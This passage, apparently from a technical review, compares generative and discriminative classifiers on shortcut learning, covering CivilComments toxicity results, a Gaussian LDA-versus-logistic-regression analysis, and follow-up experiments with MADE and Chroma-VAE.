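| $p(x \mid y)$ | 79.8 | 61.4 |

Training a model to predict the text without the label made no difference, which is good evidence against the idea that generative training helps simply by teaching better general features. The 26-point gain requires both a model of the text given the label and the decision rule that uses it.

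The gain is smaller against a better discriminative classifier. The separate transformer encoder, which reads the whole comment in both directions, reached 53.3% with standard training and 58.1% with balanced classes. Most of the 26-point gain therefore reflects how badly this particular language model does as a discriminative classifier. The encoder has more parameters than the generative model (67 million against 42 million), so size doesn't favour the generative model.

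The generative model's ordinary accuracy drops to 79.8%. A classifier that never flags anything would do better, because about 89% of comments in the CivilComments test set are non-toxic (inferred from results in a later study below). If the generative model catches about 70% of toxic comments, it must also flag nearly a fifth of the harmless ones. A discriminative model can also catch more toxic comments, while flagging more harmless ones, if its probability threshold for flagging is lowered. The comparison would be fairer if Li, Kumar and Pathak had lowered that threshold until both models had the same ordinary accuracy.

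To explain the result, they tracked the size of the gradient during training, which measures how strongly each example still changes the model. They averaged it separately over majority examples and over toxic comments about Black people, the minority group in this test. In the discriminative model, the majority's gradient soon fell almost to zero because the shortcut already classified those examples correctly. The minority's gradient started high and then also declined. In the generative model, the two groups' gradients stayed similar throughout training and grew slightly.

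This fits the idea that a discriminative model stops learning from an example once a shortcut lets it classify that example correctly. It is weaker evidence that the generative model keeps learning about the class. The researchers note that the generative model's gradient never vanishes, because it can always make a given text more probable. But Fetaya and colleagues showed that, for images, the label accounts for a tiny part of a generative model's loss. If the same holds for text, most of the gradient that persists comes from predicting the words and has little to do with toxicity.

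### The opposite result on the same dataset

*Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on CivilComments with GPT-2, an autoregressive language model, and BERT, a transformer encoder. The table shows ordinary and worst-group accuracy in percent for models trained from scratch at three sizes and for pretrained versions.

| Model | 3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pretrained |
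|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.6 / 38.1 | 91.7 / 43.3 | 91.9 / 42.2 | 93.0 / 44.8 |
| GPT-2, label first (generative) | 88.6 / 0.0 | 89.7 / 27.1 | 90.0 / 36.7 | 88.3 / 32.8 |
| GPT-2, label last | 89.3 / 3.8 | 91.6 / 52.9 | 92.1 / 54.0 | 92.5 / 40.6 |

The last two rows compare nearly the same two versions as Li, Kumar and Pathak did. The version with the label last has better worst-group accuracy at every size, whereas they found the other version better by 26 points.

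The smallest generative model had evidently learned to answer "non-toxic" every time, so its failure wasn't caused by a shortcut. A classifier that did this would have an accuracy equal to the share of non-toxic comments and a worst-group accuracy of zero. If 88.6% of comments were non-toxic, its weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall across the classes, would be 0.833, which is what Kasa and colleagues report for the model. Another small model in the study, trained to fill in masked words, has exactly the same three scores, so it had evidently learned to do this too.

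How often a model predicts "toxic" may explain the larger models' results too. Kasa and colleagues chose their checkpoints by weighted F1, which favours the common class, while Li, Kumar and Pathak chose theirs by class-balanced accuracy. The first method produced generative classifiers with high ordinary accuracy and low worst-group accuracy, and the second produced the opposite. I think this difference in checkpoint selection is the most likely reason the studies disagree, though they also differ in architecture and training. Plotting both accuracies over a range of thresholds would settle the question. For now, CivilComments is weak evidence for either side.

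Kasa and colleagues also built a text test in which class balance matters less. They had a language model rewrite film reviews from SST-2, a sentiment dataset, putting most positive reviews in Gen Z slang and most negative ones in Shakespearean English. When 90% of the reviews followed this pattern, generative GPT-2's worst-group accuracy was near zero, against about 27% for BERT. Both models had learned to use style as a shortcut for sentiment, GPT-2 more completely. But BERT and GPT-2 differ in architecture and pretraining, so the researchers don't treat this as a causal test.

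### Why the shortcut loses in a Gaussian example

Li, Kumar and Pathak also constructed an example without images, deep networks or noise augmentation. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and there are three kinds of feature:

$$x_{core} \sim \mathcal N(y, \sigma^2), \qquad x_{spu} = \begin{cases} yB & \text{with probability } 0.9 \\ -yB & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad x_{noise} \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma_{noise}^2)$$

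The core feature is reliable when $\sigma$ is small. The spurious feature is a shortcut that indicates the right class 90% of the time, and $B$ sets its size. About a thousand noise features are unrelated to the label, but a classifier can use them to memorise individual training examples.

The generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). It fits a Gaussian to each class, with means $\mu_{+1}$ and $\mu_{-1}$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and then applies Bayes' rule. With equally common classes, this gives a weighted sum of the features with weights

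$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+1} - \mu_{-1})$$

Within a class the features are independent, so with enough data each weight is the difference between the two class means divided by the variance. The core feature's weight is $2/\sigma^2$. The spurious feature averages $0.8B$ in one class and $-0.8B$ in the other, and its variance within a class is $B^2 - (0.8B)^2 = 0.36B^2$, so its weight is $1.6B/(0.36B^2)$, or about $4.4/B$. Since the feature's value is $B$ or $-B$, it moves the score up or down by about 4.4, however large $B$ is.

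Dividing the score by the core weight shows what this does to a decision. With $s = +1$ or $-1$ for the sign of the spurious feature, LDA predicts $+1$ when

$$x_{core} + 2.2\,\sigma^2 s > 0$$

At $\sigma = 0.15$ the shortcut contributes only 0.05, while the core feature is typically 1 or −1. A minority example, in which the shortcut points the wrong way, is misclassified only if its core feature lies more than six standard deviations from its average. LDA therefore has essentially no accuracy gap between the groups. It still gives the shortcut some weight, however. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) proves for a similar pair of features that LDA keeps some weight on a spurious feature as long as it helps predict the label.

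The discriminative classifier is logistic regression. When some weighted sum separates the training classes perfectly, training it without a penalty on large weights leads to the maximum-margin solution, which puts every training example on the correct side using the smallest possible weights. About a thousand noise features with variance 0.36 form a vector roughly 19 times as long as the core feature's typical value, so a very small weight on the noise is enough to memorise one example. The smallest-weight solution therefore uses the shortcut for the 90% of examples where it works and memorises the noise in the rest. The memorised noise doesn't help on new data, so accuracy falls on examples where the shortcut fails. In the experiments, logistic regression needed thousands of training examples before it stopped relying heavily on the shortcut, whereas LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight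 after 16.

With $\sigma = 0.6$, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and minority examples. This follows from the formula, where the shortcut's weight relative to the core feature's has risen from 0.05 to 0.8 because the core weight has fallen by a factor of 16 and the shortcut's has stayed the same. Here are the accuracies, in percent, that the two methods would reach with unlimited data, along with those of a rule that uses only the core feature.

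| Rule at $\sigma = 0.6$ | Majority | Minority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| LDA | 99.9 | 63.1 | 96.2 |
| Logistic regression | 99.0 | 84.3 | 97.5 |

Logistic regression finds the ideal weights in this limit, which give the shortcut half as much influence as LDA does. LDA gives the shortcut too much influence because it fits a bell curve to a feature that takes just two values. The experiments used at most 4,096 examples, so their accuracies differ from these, but the order is the same.

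Li, Kumar and Pathak then varied $B$ and the strength of the noise features with 32 training examples. LDA had better ordinary and worst-group accuracy when the noise was strong, and logistic regression did better on both when it was weak. In between, logistic regression had better ordinary accuracy and LDA had better worst-group accuracy. They match the first outcome to Waterbirds and FMoW, and the third to CelebA and CivilComments. They assigned these datasets by their results, since nobody knows how to measure $B$ or $\sigma$ for a photograph, so the example can't be used to predict where a generative advantage will appear. It does show that one is possible without noise augmentation or a large network.

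### When generative classifiers learn the shortcut

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, generative and discriminative training produce the same classifier, because Bayes' rule turns the true $p(x \mid y)$ into the true $p(y \mid x)$. If a shortcut carries information about the label in training, both will use it. Any advantage for the generative approach must come from limited data or imperfect models, so either approach can do better depending on the setting. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) is motivated by the same problem in image generators, which learn the spurious correlations in their training data along with everything else.

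Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues had already found in *Chroma-VAE* (2022) that generative models alone do not prevent shortcut learning. They observed that a shortcut tends to take up very little of a variational autoencoder's compressed code. To avoid the shortcut, they train the autoencoder to put it in one small part of the code, then train a second classifier on the rest. This method uses a generative model's ability to represent the whole input, but it doesn't rely on Bayes' rule to ignore the shortcut.

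Kasa and colleagues object that the Gaussian example mixes the objective with the method of fitting, because LDA has an exact formula and assumes Gaussian data, while logistic regression is fitted step by step. Their point about fitting is reasonable, but the one about assumptions is only half right, since the spurious feature isn't Gaussian and LDA does worse at $\sigma = 0.6$ because it assumes otherwise.

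For a closer match, they trained two small networks by gradient descent on similar data, but with a spurious feature that varies around two values. The networks were an ordinary discriminative network with 17,410 parameters and MADE, a generative network with 18,440 parameters that predicts each feature from the class and the features before it. The discriminative network had higher overall and worst-group accuracy at every amount of training data, and a pair of small transformers showed the same pattern.

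This shows that matching size and training procedure doesn't guarantee a generative advantage. But MADE seems to have fitted the data poorly. Its accuracy fell almost to chance as Kasa and colleagues added up to 64 noise features. Such features have the same distribution in both classes, so they should cancel out when the classes are compared. MADE's accuracy also barely improved when the core feature became more reliable, though a well-fitted model would have given that feature more weight. One likely cause is that MADE, like LDA, describes each feature with a single bell curve, while the spurious feature has two peaks within each class. Letting the model use two bell curves per feature would show how much of the failure comes from this poor fit rather than from modeling $p(x \mid y)$ at all.
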